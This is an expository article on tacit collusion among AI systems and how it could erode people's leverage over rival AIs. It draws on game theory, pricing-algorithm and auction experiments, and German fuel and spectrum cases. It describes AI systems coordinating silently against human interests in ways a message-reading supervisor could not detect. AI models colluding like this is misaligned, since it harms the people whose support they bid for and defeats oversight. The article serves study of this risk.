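# Tacit collusion among AI systems as a threat to human bargaining leverage

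## How rival bidders give people leverage, and how silent collusion would take it away

Tacit collusion occurs when rivals hold back from competing, to their joint gain, without communicating or agreeing to do so. Economists worked out the theory for firms that sell to the same customers. For example, two petrol stations on one road may keep their prices high for years although the owners never speak. The theory applies equally to rival buyers. One hope about advanced AI is that, if several systems need things that people can give or withhold, people could make the systems bid against each other and take the best offer, but this works only as long as the systems keep competing.

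The hope that rivalry between AI systems will give people leverage usually comes up in discussions of misaligned systems, meaning those whose goals differ from those of the people they should serve. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying*, an essay that attacks the idea, summarizes it this way: systems misaligned with humanity are probably misaligned with each other too, so people could keep some control and a good deal of value by placing them in situations where each does better by siding with humans. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by having AI systems bid for human support. Any conclusion about human support must therefore be inferred from economic theory, records of real markets, and experiments with programs that set prices or bid in auctions.

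### What people have to offer, and who is bidding

Human support means anything an AI system needs that people can give or withhold: labour, money, votes, legal permission, access to computers and energy, or backing against a rival. Support gives people bargaining leverage, the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something if they refused or chose its rival. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) traces human leverage over AI to two sources, the AI's dependence on what humans supply and the costs humans can impose on it if bargaining fails. When AI systems bid for human support, people's leverage comes from that dependence.

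The bidder may be an AI system that pursues its own goals, or a company or state that acts through one. Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses an intermediate case, in which agents would buy, sell and bargain for their human principals with little direct oversight. The arithmetic of bidding is the same in all these cases, because it depends only on what each bidder stands to gain and how it acts.

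### The arithmetic of restraint

Suppose human support is worth 100 to each of two bidders, and the least people will accept for it is 10, their reserve offer. In each round, the bidders make offers simultaneously, people take the higher one, and a coin toss settles a tie.

If one bidder offers just over 10, the other can offer 11, win for certain and keep 89, whereas matching the offer would give it only an even chance of keeping about 90. The first bidder then does better by offering 12, and the offers climb until they are close to 100. At that point the winner keeps almost nothing, and neither bidder can gain by changing its offer. Economists use this outcome, called the one-shot Nash equilibrium, as the competitive benchmark, because each party does the best it can in a single round given what the others do. People end up with about 90 more than the least they would have accepted. Mohseni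 assumes that the bidders compete and derives the same result in a more general model, in which two or more AIs bid for the human population as a partner and raise the human share until the winner gains nothing by winning.

Now suppose both bidders keep offering 10. Each wins half the time and keeps 90 when it wins, so it gains 45 a round on average, and people get their bare minimum. Either bidder could still take almost the whole 90 in any round by offering slightly more than its rival. The prospect of later rounds can deter it. How much those rounds count depends on the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next round relative to this one.

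Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, give the standard derivation for two sellers, and it carries over to bidders with the signs reversed. Let each bidder follow one rule: offer 10 as long as everyone has offered 10, and after any higher offer bid 100 from then on. A bidder that keeps to the rule expects 45 now, 45d in the next round, 45d² in the one after, and so on, which adds up to 45/(1 − d). A bidder that breaks it takes nearly 90 at once and nothing afterwards. Restraint therefore holds if

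45/(1 − d) ≥ 90, that is, if d ≥ 1/2.

With n bidders, each wins only one round in n, so the average gain from restraint falls to 90/n per round, while the reward for outbidding the others stays at 90. The condition becomes d ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three bidders and 0.8 for five. If the stakes are the same in every round, this threshold doesn't depend on how much the support is worth, so it is the same for bidders competing for something worth a million as for something worth 100.

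These thresholds are easy to meet. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if the discount factor reflects only the interest rate, two rivals can sustain tacit collusion at any rate up to 100 per cent per round. For five rivals, the formula gives a limit of 25 per cent. Companies that revise their offers every day or week face far lower rates per round. Impatience would protect people only if a bidder had some other reason to discount the future, for instance if an AI system expected its developer to replace it before the next round.

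Other features of the contest can have a larger effect. The table applies the formulas of Ivaldi and colleagues to the bidding example, changing one feature at a time.

| Change to the two-bidder example | Restraint holds if d is at least | Numerical case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| n equal bidders | 1 − 1/n | 0.80 for five bidders |
| The weaker bidder wins only a share s of the rounds | 1 − s | 0.70 if it wins 30 per cent |
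| Bidding takes place only every T periods | (1/2)^(1/T) | 0.84 if every fourth period |
| In any later round an outsider may bid the full 100, with probability m | 1/(2 − m) | 0.67 if m is one half |
| The gain at stake grows at rate g per round | 1/(2(1 + g)) | 0.63 if it shrinks by a fifth |

The US government's vaccine purchases illustrate the row on timing. It has bought in bulk to break up collusion among its suppliers, because large, infrequent contracts raise the reward for undercutting and delay retaliation. A contest for one decisive prize, discussed in a later section, is the extreme case. The last row applies to AI systems if they come to need people less with every round. Restraint then gets harder to sustain, but the bidders also have less and less to compete for.

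Keeping offers secret also makes collusion harder to sustain. In the example, a bidder loses half its rounds by coin toss, so if people kept all offers secret, it could not tell from a single loss whether its rival had outbid it. Ivaldi and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a seller without customers cannot distinguish a rival's price cut from a slump in demand. Collusion can survive there, but only with price wars, which are sometimes triggered by bad luck alone, and it breaks down if slumps are too common.

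### Why no message need pass between the bidders

The rule in the example depends only on past offers, so a bidder that can observe those offers has all the information it needs to follow the rule and to check whether its rival is following it.

Economists call such a rule a reward-punishment strategy, in which a party cooperates while its rivals do and responds to a deviation with a period of intense competition. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion as the use of such strategies and likens it to a self-enforcing contract, since no court enforces it. The deviator must lose more from the punishment than it gained by deviating, and carrying out the punishment must be in the other parties' own interest. Bidding 100 meets the second requirement because competing is each bidder's best reply once everyone expects competition.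 The punishment can also be temporary. With a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds at 100 followed by a return to 10 are enough to make the deviation a net loss.

It is much less clear how rivals would arrive at such a rule without talking. In the example, an offer of 30 or 60 is as stable as an offer of 10, because the size of the gain cancels out of the condition. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory identifies the possible outcomes but gives little guidance on which one a given industry will reach, if it reaches a collusive one at all. In *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) distinguish environments where silent coordination is enough to raise profits from those where firms would have to communicate. Colluding silently may also limit how much firms gain. In *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, Harrington (2011) models firms that all know a price increase will be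 matched but do not know who should lead or how far to go, and finds that their prices settle below the best collusive level. Bidders in the same position would settle on offers somewhere above the reserve offer, so people would keep part of what competition would have brought them.

Petrol retailing in Perth, Western Australia, provides a rare record of how firms learn to hold back from competing on price. Stations must file the next day's prices with the state government by 2 pm. The government publishes them that afternoon, and the prices then stand for 24 hours. Byrne and de Roos (2019) used fifteen years of these filings in *Learning to Coordinate*. From April 2009 BP, the largest retailer, raised its prices every Wednesday and its competitors followed on Thursday. That August, Caltex moved its increases to Friday and the others followed. BP kept to Wednesdays for four months, although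 this made its stations 10 to 15 per cent more expensive than the competition for two days each week. A short price war followed. In March 2010 BP skipped one Wednesday increase and raised prices on Thursday instead, and a week later its main rivals were all raising theirs on Thursdays. By August 2012 all the retailers raised prices on the same day with no leader, and between increases most stations cut prices by exactly two cents a litre each day.

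Average margins in Perth rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents after. Part of that rise was national. Byrne and de Roos compared Perth with other Australian cities and estimated the local increase at 3.49 cents, or as little as 1.00 cent with a longer sample. The case concerns oil companies and supermarkets, whose managers had years to study each other. The phrase "without communicating" needs some care here, because the paper treats BP's prices as signals of what BP intended. The stations' public prices took the place of messages, and public offers to the human population could do the same for AI bidders.

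### Other reasons for a low offer

Explicit collusion is the same restraint reached by communication or agreement. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its member states on economic policy, likewise distinguishes explicit collusion, which rests on an agreement, from tacit collusion, in which competitors coordinate by recognising that they depend on one another. The people whose support is for sale get the same offer of 10 either way. The difference matters for prevention, because a supervisor who reads every message between two AI systems could catch explicit collusion and find no trace of the tacit kind.

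*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* centres on a parable about a tribe facing two colonising nations that hate each other. The tribe offers to guide one nation to the territory's resources and help it trap the other, in return for protection. But the nations deal with each other far more often than either deals with the tribe. They trade concessions on other matters, the rival nation outbids the tribe, and the two divide the territory between them. This kind of alliance requires negotiation and a division of the spoils. Tacit collusion requires neither, so two AI systems might manage it even with no way to communicate.

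Offers can also be low because the support is worth little. Mohseni stresses that competition sets the price of what humans supply but cannot create demand for it, so as AI systems stop needing people, even intense bidding brings people nothing. Suppose that support is worth 15 to each bidder instead of 100. Full competition then yields an offer of about 15, and an observer who still thought support was worth 100 would suspect collusion. A low offer is evidence of collusion only if it is below the competitive benchmark, and calculating that benchmark requires knowing what support is worth to the bidders.

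The example also treats people as a single seller. Mohseni shows that if many separate groups can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however much the AI needs the input. This can happen even if the bidders compete fully. Copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may instead bargain as one party, in which case there was never a second bidder to collude with. A law that banned payment for votes would also hold offers down without any strategy by the bidders. Similarly, Harrington notes that sellers' prices may be high because of a price floor that they lobbied the government to impose. Collusion is distinguished by a link between what one bidder offers now and what all the bidders offer later.

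### Programs that learn by trial and error

Harrington begins with two managers who sell identical goods online. Each installs a pricing program without knowing that the other has done so, and neither understands how the programs work. Profits dip at first, then prices start to rise, and both managers are pleased enough to keep the software. The story is hypothetical, but this type of program exists. OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) explains that a reinforcement learning algorithm works by trial and error, varying its actions and observing the results to make its reward as large as possible.

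According to Fisher (2025), early empirical work on programs that learn to avoid competition focused on a simple learning method called Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run value of each action. In the bidding example, the actions would be the possible offers from 10 to 100, with a separate set of estimates for each pair of offers the bidders might have made in the previous round. The program usually picks the offer with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another at random. After each round, it moves the estimate for the offer it just made slightly towards the gain it received plus the discounted value of its best next offer. The programmer doesn't tell it to cooperate or punish. But because the estimates depend on the rival's last offer, the program can learn to follow low offers with low offers and a high offer with high ones, which is a reward-punishment strategy.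 *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) describes reinforcement learners that came to deter each other from competing through the threat of retaliation. Hadfield and Koh report that independent programs in simulated markets have reached prices above the competitive benchmark. For bidders, the equivalent is an offer below that benchmark.

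## Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had competing Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market until their behaviour settled. The programs were not told to cooperate and could not send messages, yet they ended up charging well above the competitive price.

### The simulated market

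Two firms sell similar but not identical products, each of which costs 1 to make. Customers buy one product, the other, or neither. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. A firm that cuts its price attracts customers but doesn't take the whole market. In a critique of the experiment, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, give the exact reference points. At the competitive benchmark both firms charge 1.473 and earn 0.223 a round. If they set prices jointly to maximise total profit, as a monopolist would, both charge 1.925 and earn 0.338, about half as much again.

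In every round, each program picks one of 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It remembers only the two prices from the round before, so it can find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. With 15 possible prices in each, it has 3,375 estimates to learn. After each round it revises one of them:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

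The 0.95 is the discount factor. The other two weights set how fast the program learns, and Calvano and colleagues varied them widely.

At first, the programs chose prices entirely at random. In the main experiment, the probability of a random choice in round t was e^(−0.000004t), which is about two thirds after 100,000 rounds and less than 2 per cent after a million. A session ended once neither program had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 consecutive rounds. At the midpoint of the settings tested, this took 850,000 rounds on average.

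Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the programs captured. The share averaged 85 per cent over 1,000 sessions in the main experiment and was between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration speeds. The share fell as they added sellers, though apparently more slowly than in experiments with human subjects.

| Change to the main experiment | Share of the profit gap captured |
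|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand varies strongly at random | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Another seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| Customers see the products as identical | over 77% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

The case of identical products is closest to the earlier bidding example, where the higher offer always wins. If the two bidders in that example captured 77 per cent of the possible gain, people would be offered about 31 instead of nearly 100. That figure only illustrates the size of the effect, since these programs set prices and never bid.

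### What happened when one program undercut the other

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because two programs would also charge too much if they had failed to learn that a price cut would raise their profits. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested whether the programs would punish each other for cutting prices. After training, the researchers took control of one program for a single round and made it charge the price that would earn it the most in that round. The other program kept following its learned strategy.

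In the round after the cut, the rival lowered its own price by about 13 per cent, however deep the cut had been. If both programs had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to roughly 1.54. The undercutting program, now back in control of its own price, also charged a low price, slightly above the rival's on average. Both then raised their prices in steps, and in most cases they returned to the old level after five to seven rounds. The undercutting program gained in one round but lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit overall. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

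This punishment is milder than the one in the bidding example, where a single higher offer ended restraint for good. The programs never learned to punish permanently. According to Calvano and colleagues, this is because one program would sooner or later have undercut the other by chance while they were still exploring, and both would then have been stuck at low prices.

Further checks suggest that the programs had learned a strategy and were not merely making a mistake. Programs without memory, which cannot punish price cuts, set prices close to competitive levels. Prices were also close to competitive when the programs gave little weight to future profits, since the 16 per cent in the table is not much more than the coarse price grid would produce by itself. Settings with harsher punishments also had higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. After a small forced price cut, both programs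 cut their prices further before raising them again, which would be odd if they were just drifting back to their usual prices. In about half the sessions, each program's strategy was a best reply to the other's along the path they actually followed, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2 per cent of their potential profit.

### Slow learning and familiar rivals

Calvano and colleagues concede that the time scale is a problem. If firms changed prices once an hour, a million rounds would take 114 years. The programs also discount future profits. At a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 rounds away counts for only 0.6 per cent of the same profit now, and one hundreds of thousands of rounds away counts for practically nothing. The later version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science*, therefore concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive strategies only on timescales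 irrelevant to the firm's objective.

The slowness comes from how the programs explore. A threat is useless against a rival that picks most of its prices at random, so the best reply is to charge one fixed price and ignore what the rival did last. Den Boer and colleagues showed this in a version with two prices, high and low. One collusive strategy, win-stay lose-shift, charges the high price if both firms charged the same price in the previous round and the low price otherwise. With the settings they used, it could not be a stable outcome until exploration had been declining for about 12,300 rounds. Both programs ended up using it in 41 per cent of runs. More than half of the runs settled on pairs of strategies that were not best replies to each other.

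Firms could avoid the wait by training their programs in a simulation first, as Calvano and colleagues point out. But the programs would then have practised against a stand-in for their real competitor. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn tested whether collusion survives when programs face a new competitor. They trained pairs of programs in separate runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, then matched programs from different runs and switched learning off. Collusion vanished and prices fell on average to the competitive level, because each program had learned to coordinate with the specific partner it trained with.

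Calvano and colleagues had tried a similar rematch in which the programs kept learning. The programs' share of the profit gap dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered to somewhat below 85 in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw collusion return with further learning, but judged the process too slow for a real market. Human rivals are even harder to predict. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that results vary greatly when Q-learning programs face people, because people use many different strategies.

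Pricing programs may be able to keep prices high even against unfamiliar rivals, which would be bad for buyers. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program see only its own last price, it could no longer tailor its behaviour to one partner, and in some settings the high prices survived a change of rival. Firms might therefore collude reliably by designing their programs along similar lines. *Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer and colleagues, treats this need for similarity as a reason to doubt that firms would collude this way without an explicit agreement. In the experiments, competitors use the same algorithm with the same settings and start it at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried outperformed it.

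In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) found that collusion between two Q-learning programs weakened when they changed their prices at separate random times, but held up when each program could see its rival's current price. AI systems bidding for human support could be more alike than the pricing programs of ordinary firms, especially if a few developers build them with similar methods. Collusion's need for similar programs would then give people less protection, but none of these experiments tests such systems.

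### Do the programs really deter undercutting?

Other critics accept that prices end up high but doubt that threats keep them there. Conjeaud and colleagues cite Abada and Lambin, who attribute the apparent collusion to a lack of exploration. Den Boer and colleagues point to related research by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in which programs ended up competing when they also estimated what the prices they had not chosen would have earned.

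A price war after a forced price cut is ambiguous evidence that the programs punish undercutting. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars also follow when one program raises its price, even though a rival has little reason to punish an increase that brings it more customers.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, examined the question most thoroughly. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs and first reproduced the original result: a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, and in 960 pairs the rival responded with the same kind of price drop. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible situations led back to the same resting point, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. They also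 matched the trained programs with a scripted rival that charged a high price until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's most damaging result is that the programs could have profited from undercutting. For each program, they calculated the best plan against its partner's fixed strategy, including plans that depart from the usual price for many rounds. The best plan would have raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. Calvano and colleagues had written that a trained program leaves very little room for exploitation, however clever its opponent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the kind of deviation each team tested. As they read it, the original test covered only single departures from the usual path, which are indeed unprofitable. When they retrained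 five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 per cent.

On their account, prices stay high because neither program ever tries the plan that would beat the other. Customers pay about as much whatever the reason, but the reason could matter to people with support to offer, because a bidder that can plan several rounds ahead could profit by offering them more, at least until its rival adapted. Their results apply to Q-learning in one simulated market and leave open whether more advanced programs would learn a genuine threat. Threats may not be necessary. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) reports seemingly collusive behaviour from programs that could not observe their rivals, a finding discussed in a later section on remedies.

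### Faster programs

Q-learning updates one estimate at a time and treats prices of 1.50 and 1.51 as unrelated. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced Q-learning with soft actor-critic, a more modern method that uses one neural network to estimate each price's value and another to choose the price. What it learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices, and it can explore more where it is less certain. Frick kept the same market but allowed any price within the range.

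The programs could reach a collusive outcome within about 50,000 rounds, or roughly six years of hourly price changes. Frick then repeated the forced-undercutting test over 100 sessions. Undercutting was unprofitable in 36 per cent of cases. In those cases, the rival program punished the price cut for one round before both programs gradually raised their prices again. When undercutting was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a per cent.

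This weakens the objection about speed, but the method is far from reliable. On average, the programs captured about 30 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Programs that chose prices at random would have captured 40 per cent, because almost all the available prices are above the competitive level. High profit is therefore weak evidence of collusion in this market without a test of how the programs respond to undercutting. Frick also mentions that another method, proximal policy optimisation, captured over 80 per cent in around 5,000 rounds, but it did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did, which a rival could easily exploit. Frick leaves rematching with unfamiliar rivals to future work, so the objection of Eschenbaum and colleagues remains unanswered.

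### Filling stations in Germany

Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where filling stations must report every price change to a public authority as it happens. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses the stations' price reports from 2016 to 2018 to study how margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, changed.

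No public record shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large those changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 30 per cent of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017.

Stations that adopted the software might have had better managers or differed from other stations in other ways that affected margins. To address this, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for a decision by its head office, which should not depend on conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9 per cent. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change, which suggests that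 the software affected competition and did not just help stations predict demand or costs.

Among pairs of neighbouring stations, average margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 per cent, if both stations adopted a pricing program, but did not change if only one did. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, since Assad reported 28 per cent in an earlier draft. But the pattern held up in the version that Assad and colleagues published in 2024, and it extended to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

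The higher margins appeared only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then the stations were also more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, while their response to price increases had not changed. This is consistent with the software having learned that undercutting is unprofitable. But a year contains fewer than 9,000 hourly price changes, far too few for the Q-learning programs in the simulations to learn this. The commercial software must have learned in a different way, or people may have adjusted its rules. It is impossible to tell which from the price records, and Assad and colleagues stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved.

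Automated pricing can also make competition fiercer. In a study of online retail, *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, firms that began using repricing tools cut their prices by about 17 per cent, and prices across the market fell by nearly 10 per cent. The companies that sell these tools responded by deliberately designing "resetting" strategies to escape the price war. These strategies regularly raise a price in the hope that competitors will follow, and the study found that they worked.

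## Bidding programs that learned to bid low

The closest laboratory match to a contest for human support is an auction in which the bidders are learning programs.

In a first-price auction, everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays only the runner-up's bid. Suppose an item is worth 1 to you and your rival bids 0.60. A bid of 0.80 wins in both formats, but you pay 0.80 in the first and 0.60 in the second. A second-price bidder can safely bid the item's full value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. A first-price bidder has to work out the lowest bid that will win. The earlier example of two bidders for human support was a first-price auction, since the winner owed people whatever it had offered. Wage offers, the subject of the next section, have the same form.

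### A million auctions between two programs

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Banchio and Skrzypacz tested pairs of Q-learning programs in both auction formats. The item was worth 1 to each program in every auction, and each program chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. At the competitive benchmark, both would bid the maximum, 0.95. They ran each format 1,000 times, with 1,000,000 auctions per run.

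These programs used the same learning rule as the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.99, but were simpler. Each had only 19 estimates, one per bid, and after an auction it revised only the estimate for the bid it had just made. The estimates started far too high, which led the programs to try every bid early on. They also bid at random 2.5 per cent of the time at first, and this share fell towards zero.

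The programs settled on bids of 0.95 in the second-price format. In the first-price format they settled on a wide range of much lower bids, and the seller received 0.24 on average. If human support were worth 100 to each bidder, these results would correspond to an offer of 24 instead of 95.

The usual theory of reward and punishment doesn't predict such a gap. By Banchio and Skrzypacz's formulas, two bidders who threatened to bid 0.95 forever after any deviation could both keep bidding 0.05 if their discount factor was at least 0.49 in the first-price format or 0.51 in the second-price format. If they took turns winning, the threshold would be 0.63 in the first-price format and 0.03 in the second-price format, which would make collusion much easier in the second-price format, yet the programs bid competitively there.

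### Why the bids come back down

Suppose both programs bid 0.30, so each wins half the auctions. The table shows what one of them would gain on average per auction from each of four bids while its rival stays at 0.30.

| Own bid | First-price gain | Second-price gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

In the first-price format, a program that experiments with higher bids learns that 0.35 is the best of them, because it beats the rival's 0.30 by a single increment. The rival now loses every auction, so it lowers its estimate for 0.30 and starts trying other bids. If it also lands on 0.35, the programs are tied again, but each now gains only 0.325 per auction. The program that moved first still has a favourable estimate for 0.30, from when that bid gained it 0.35 per auction, so it tries 0.30 again. If its rival happens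 to experiment with low bids at about the same time, both learn that low bids earn more and settle there.

Second-price auctions put no similar downward pressure on bids. A program that wins with a bid of 0.95 against 0.30 pays 0.30, the same as if it had bid 0.35, so it gains nothing by bidding lower. Its rival can win again only by raising its own bid.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against several others. One was that the programs had trouble finding profitable higher bids in the first-price format, where there are fewer of them. But the pattern hardly changed when the programs could experiment only with the bids just above and below their current one. Another was that the programs never discovered low bids in the second-price format. But when the researchers started them at 0.40 with enough experimentation, second-price bids still climbed to the competitive level. The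 researchers also added an artificial pull towards lower bids, which brought bids below the competitive level in both formats.

The low bids don't rest on a threat of punishment, because these programs keep no record of past play and so cannot learn a rule such as "bid high after being outbid". A losing program raises its bid only because its estimate of the old bid's value has fallen. In the pricing experiments of Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, programs without memory charged close to competitive prices.

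In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Banchio and Mantegazza developed a theory of this process and named it spontaneous coupling. Each program's gain depends on what both programs do, so their estimation errors become correlated even though the programs experiment independently. The programs then tend to raise and lower their bids together. The errors last because a program rarely updates its estimates for actions it seldom takes.

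This restraint is never fully stable. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let the two programs keep experimenting once every 1,000 auctions, for 100 million auctions, the programs kept moving among several low bids. A bidder that understood this could have won almost every auction by bidding one increment more.

### Disclosure, extra bidders and a minimum price

Banchio and Skrzypacz prevented the low bidding by giving the programs, after each first-price auction, the lowest bid that would have won. A program could then calculate what each of its 19 bids would have earned and update all its estimates at once. If the rival had bid 0.35, the estimate for 0.30 fell immediately, because 0.30 would have lost. Outdated estimates no longer led the programs back to low bids, and they ended up bidding about 0.90, which is effectively competitive because a bidder tied at 0.90 gains nothing by moving to 0.95.

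Google introduced the same kind of disclosure in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn, however, that such disclosure could backfire if bidding programs remembered recent bids, because they could learn to take turns winning. Publishing the winning offers for human support could help a simple learner see that it should have offered more, but it would also let a more strategic bidder monitor its rivals.

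Adding a third bidder made the first-price auction more competitive at the original discount factor of 0.99, but collusion returned when the researchers raised the discount factor to 0.999.

A minimum price of 0.20 also failed to restore competition. The bids below it disappeared, but the remaining bids were spread roughly as before. Banchio and Skrzypacz suggest that a minimum price can help programs coordinate just above it. Bids below the minimum can never win, so when a rival bids at random, the lowest valid bid wins more often than it otherwise would. For people selling their support, a higher minimum offer would raise the least they could be paid, but it would not make the bidders compete to pay more than that.

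Adding a third bid drawn at random between 0 and 1 had a larger effect. The two programs then mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, whereas both would have bid 0.50 if they had coordinated perfectly.

### How much depends on the algorithm

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner reproduced the low bids in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2024), but traced them to particular settings. In the original experiment, the programs' estimates started at 100, the value of winning every auction for free forever. When Bichler and colleagues started the estimates at zero and kept the rate of experimentation constant, the programs learned to bid competitively. Bids also rose when the researchers cut the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.25.

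Changing one of the two bidders had a similar effect. Against Exp3, a method that chooses bids at random but favours those that have been profitable, the Q-learning program gradually learned to compete. Most other combinations of common algorithms also reached the competitive level. The main exception was UCB1, which gives rarely tried bids a bonus. Two UCB1 bidders behaved much like the original Q-learning pair.

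Real advertising slots also vary in value, so Bichler and colleagues drew a new value for each of three bidders in every auction and ran ten million auctions. The original Q-learning program now brought the seller 0.506 per auction, slightly more than the 0.496 expected under competition. They conclude that collusion is the exception, and even less likely in real markets, where bidders use different software and conditions keep changing. This is good evidence about advertising, but weaker evidence about a contest between two AI systems built in similar ways, which would be closer to the case in which the low bids appeared.

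Bichler and colleagues offer another explanation for low revenue in first-price advertising auctions. Advertisers hire specialist firms to bid for them and often judge these firms by return on investment, the gain per unit of money spent. A bidder with this goal bids further below what the ad slot is worth to it than a profit-maximising bidder would. With three such bidders, competitive revenue is 0.344 in a first-price auction but 0.502 in a second-price one. Someone who assumed the bidders were maximising profit could mistake the difference for collusion. People could make the same mistake with AI systems, whose goals they may not know.

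In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) varied ten features of the auction and the Q-learning programs across 1,024 runs. Average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones, so the large gap between formats disappeared. The number of bidders mattered most, with revenue rising by 21.3 per cent when it went from two to four. Raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.95 lowered revenue by about 0.09. Averaged over all settings, programs that updated every estimate after each auction paid the seller about 0.07 less than programs that updated only one. Disclosure, the remedy that worked for Banchio and Skrzypacz, may therefore depend on their settings as much as the original problem did.

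In a related pricing game, the choice of algorithm can rule out collusion. Nisan and Zerah (2026) studied learners that eventually stop choosing any action that has almost always done worse than some particular alternative. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* proves that two such learners end up at or near the competitive price in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues simulated. Many standard algorithms belong to this class, but Q-learning does not, because it can accept a lower gain now for the sake of later gains. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limit of their result, since "sufficiently clever" agents will also look ahead and may be able to collude. None of these experiments included language-model bidders, which a later section covers.

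### Two human bidders divide the German spectrum

On 28 October 1999, the German telecoms regulator auctioned ten blocks of mobile-phone spectrum simultaneously, in rounds that were to continue until nobody raised a bid. Four operators took part. Mannesmann and T-Mobil, which each had about 40 per cent of the market, needed the new frequencies most. Observers expected the auction to last for days.

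Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2001), in *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, give the bids in millions of Deutschmarks. The minimum bid was 1 million per block. Mannesmann opened with 36.36 on each of blocks 1 to 5, 40 on each of blocks 6 to 9, and 56 on the larger block 10. In the second round, T-Mobil bid 40.01 on each of the first five blocks and did not bid on the others. The two smaller operators withdrew, nobody bid in the third round, and the auction ended. Mannesmann and T-Mobil won five blocks each.

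They managed it through the odd figure of 36.36. Klemperer (2002) points out in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* that any new bid had to be at least 10 per cent higher than the last, and 36.36 plus 10 per cent is almost exactly 40. Mannesmann's bids therefore suggested a division in which both companies would pay the same price per block. A T-Mobil manager said afterwards that there had been no agreement, but that T-Mobil had understood the first bid as an offer.

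Unlike the Q-learning programs, the two companies could also threaten each other. If T-Mobil had gone after blocks 6 to 10, Mannesmann could have raised the price of blocks 1 to 5. In an American spectrum auction in 1996–97, U.S. West made such a threat explicit. It was competing with McLeod for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. U.S. West then outbid McLeod on two licences in Iowa with bids of $313,378 and $62,378, which both ended in the lot number. McLeod understood the threat and gave up the Rochester licence.

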